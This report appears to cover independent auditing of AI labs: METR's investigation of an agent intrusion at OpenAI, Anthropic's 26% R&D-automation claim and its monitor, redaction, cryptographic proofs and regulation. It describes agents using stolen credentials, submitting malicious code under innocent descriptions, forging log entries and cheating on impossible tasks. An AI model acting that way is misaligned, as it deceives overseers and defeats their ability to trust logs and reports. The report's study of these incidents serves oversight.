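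OpenAI originally allowed the investigators two days. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way can show how agents carried out the attack, but they do not reliably show how many agents on the message board took no part in it. After METR pointed out the limits of this dataset, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. From this, it estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

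Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, because many were millions of tokens long. If each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them, which is over 30 years of full-time work. METR therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

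The AI analysts were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of the data for a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. In one incident, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the AI analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR tried to spot-check the analysts' work, but the analysts had produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had lied.

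Some agents had found a way to falsify the logs. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". An automated search found 96 transcripts with false entries, about 7% of the total. That is probably an underestimate, since the search missed at least one case METR already knew about. All the false entries METR found were small and obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find.

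METR had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did and wrote, but couldn't test explanations of why. For example, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible, and METR thinks this led agents to look for ways to cheat. One test would be to give the same model possible and impossible tasks in otherwise identical conditions and compare how often it cheats.

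According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier examples. They could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. The scope of the investigation at OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the company's safeguards and its plans to prevent another incident.

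OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's report. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, though METR's private report had over 100. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment beyond the credits, but it was aware that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Critics objected that OpenAI set restrictive terms and still got credit for an independent investigation. They would prefer something closer to an air-crash inquiry, which doesn't depend on the airline's permission.

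### What it would take to check the 26% claim

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Such figures are hard to compare with anything. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on this kind of automation as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

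The figure comes from Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj's *AI is now building AI* defines AL3, "collaborates", as the level at which the AI can do large parts of the work under close human direction, and AL4, "leads", as the level at which it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work was at AL5. Claude was at AL4 for 26% of it and at AL3 or above for more than 90%, so at least 64% was at AL3.

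Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the measurement on internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings.

Whether work is rated AL3 or AL4 depends on how the rater interprets "most of a task" and "close" direction, and small disagreements would change the result. The headline figure would fall to 19.5% if a stricter rater moved a quarter of the AL4 work down to AL3, and rise to about 32% if a more lenient rater moved a tenth of the AL3 work up to AL4.

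To reproduce and check the figure, an outsider would need:

1. the internal records, or a random sample of them, including some from teams that write little down;
2. the list of tasks and the weight given to each;
3. the instructions for the rating model, and access to the same version of it;
4. every rating, including those for February;
5. new ratings of a sample by people who don't know what the model decided;
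6. a record of what happened to the work, such as whether staff used it, redid it or threw it away.

The first four would be enough to find out whether the 26% can be reproduced, and the last two would help establish whether it means what a reader would assume.

The weights matter because tasks differ in size. Suppose Claude leads three of ten tasks, and those three take an hour each while the other seven take five hours each. Claude then leads 30% of the tasks but only about 8% of the hours (3 of 38).

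Reviewing a sample would be practical. With 300 randomly chosen tasks of equal weight, an auditor could estimate the share to within about five percentage points at the 95% confidence level. If each task took half an hour to rate, the sample would take 150 hours. To get within one point, the auditor would need about 7,400 tasks.

The increase since February is more convincing than the 26% figure. If the rating model's figures are double the true share, the true share still rose from less than 0.5% to 13%. But this assumes that the model overstated both months by the same factor and that the records were comparable. If staff began to document Claude's part in their work more carefully, some of the increase would come from better records.

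*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that other laboratories could produce the same index and have third parties validate it. That would help compare companies, but it wouldn't check Anthropic's own number.

News reports lost some of the precision. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude also collaborates on about 90% of the work, which sounds like an additional amount, but the 90% includes the 26%. The same article said that 6% to 12% of computing power goes to safety monitoring, but Raj and Mint both give these figures for safety work in general.

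#### Does the figure show that research is faster?

If Claude leads 26% of the work, that doesn't mean research is 26% faster. If Claude's part took no time and the rest took as long as before, the research would take 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because people have to supervise and correct the work, or larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead.

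METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the question of speed with much more access than the public has. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

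A reader of that assessment therefore knows roughly what is missing but can't check how METR drew its conclusions from the evidence. This matters more than usual because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Another auditor with the same files might have reached a different conclusion.

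#### The claims about oversight

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the post that introduced the 26% figure, also measures how well people can oversee the company's agents. Raj reports that an automated monitor checks every action by the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform before the action takes effect. In August the monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000.

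A low rate like this could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. A random sample of the decisions it allowed would reveal little about rare failures. Even if all 3,000 decisions in a sample proved harmless, the monitor could still have allowed about a million harmful ones in August. Having someone attempt forbidden actions and counting how many get through would be more efficient. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) mentions a red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) who spent three weeks inside Anthropic.

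METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a one-month pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

### Claims that depended on a missing fact

An auditor can check everything in a text and still miss the fact that decides whether its claim is true. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had in fact found existing papers that solved them.

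The misunderstanding came from one word on a website. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site that lists these problems, explained that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. He called Weil's statement a "dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. (Bloom was later one of the five mathematicians who rewrote OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture.)

A mathematician could have confirmed that every line of the ten solutions was correct without noticing that they had already been published. An email to Bloom would have been enough to find that out. Finding forgotten papers is useful, and it made Bloom's list more accurate, but it is a different ability from solving open problems. The design of First Proof avoids confusing the two.

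A dispute arose in September 2026 over credit for a discovery in biology. Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

Both accounts can be true, because "helped" covers anything from a useful suggestion to most of the work. To work out how much Claude contributed, an auditor would need the complete, dated conversations and the group's earlier notes and data. The auditor could also give the model the same question without the group's findings and see how much of the answer it produces. Repeating the laboratory work could confirm that the enzymes work as announced, but not who had the idea.

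### Reasons to limit access, and ways around them

Companies have good security reasons not to give every auditor full access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and each additional person or computer with access makes theft more likely. Attackers also target auditors. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. Such a key is much less valuable than model weights, but the incident supports the case against sending weights to small organizations.

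Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors test a model's internal workings without downloading it, or having them work in a secure room on the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could see the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. They compare this with the access companies already give financial auditors and potential buyers.

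METR's work at OpenAI shows that such an audit is possible. It took $400,000 in computing credits and the time of nine OpenAI researchers during a busy period. The investigators had to stop when each visit ended. They ran some experiments on the early, smaller dataset and couldn't repeat them on the full one.

Trade secrets are harder, because a secure room protects them only until the auditor publishes. A developer might reasonably want to hide a training method from its competitors, but it can give the same reason for hiding an embarrassing result. It helps if the auditor can state that a redaction affected the conclusions, as METR could. The company then can't hide that something important is missing, though the public still doesn't see the evidence.

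More access can also make an auditor less independent. An organization that depends on a company's goodwill for its next visit has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it takes no money. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, setting standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and requiring a waiting period before people move between a company and its auditor. These rules would help with conflicts of interest over money and careers, but as long as access is voluntary, the company can still decide not to invite the auditor back.

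#### Proofs about a secret model

Cryptography offers a way to check some claims without showing the auditor the weights. The procedure is roughly this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The auditor chooses test inputs.
3. The developer runs the model and returns each output, along with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
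4. The auditor checks the proofs, which reveal nothing else about the weights.

This would prevent a company from using a safer model for the audit than the one it committed to. But the proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. An ordinary run takes seconds at most. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 test answers would take 2,500 hours on one processor. If the time grows in proportion to the model's size, proofs for a model a hundred times larger would take 250,000 hours, or about ten days on 1,000 processors.

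That might be practical for an important audit, but not for every answer a company gives its users. Without proofs for those answers too, the auditor can't be sure that users get the committed model. The spot checks that Couteau and colleagues designed require less computation, but the auditor must be able to re-evaluate a few of the results.

Even a perfect proof can only verify a model's calculation. It can show that the model gave 10,000 particular answers, but someone still has to decide whether those answers are harmful and whether the inputs were the right ones to test.

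### What laws and pledges require

By December 2026 some governments could demand more than a company's own account, but many of the commitments that developers had made were voluntary.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest towards repeating tests. The European Commission can request documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough to establish whether the developer complies with the law, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including the source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers who refuse up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't require an evaluation of every model.

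California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on documents. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, summarize their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A reader can compare what the company did with what it promised. The Act doesn't require anyone outside the company to repeat the tests.

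The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, has no legal force. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Whether the accord leads to any testing depends on the auditor's instructions. An auditor hired to confirm that a company has internal controls could do so from documents and interviews, much as a person can confirm that a proof has a line for every step without checking whether each line follows.

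The pledges to embed evaluators could lead to deeper checks. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access to systems and data comparable to what its own risk-assessment teams have. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the 26% figure. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. That access should let evaluators re-rate a sample of Claude's work or rerun a safety test. But they could also "monitor" a number by only reading it off the company's dashboard each month, and the companies can withdraw because no law requires the arrangement.
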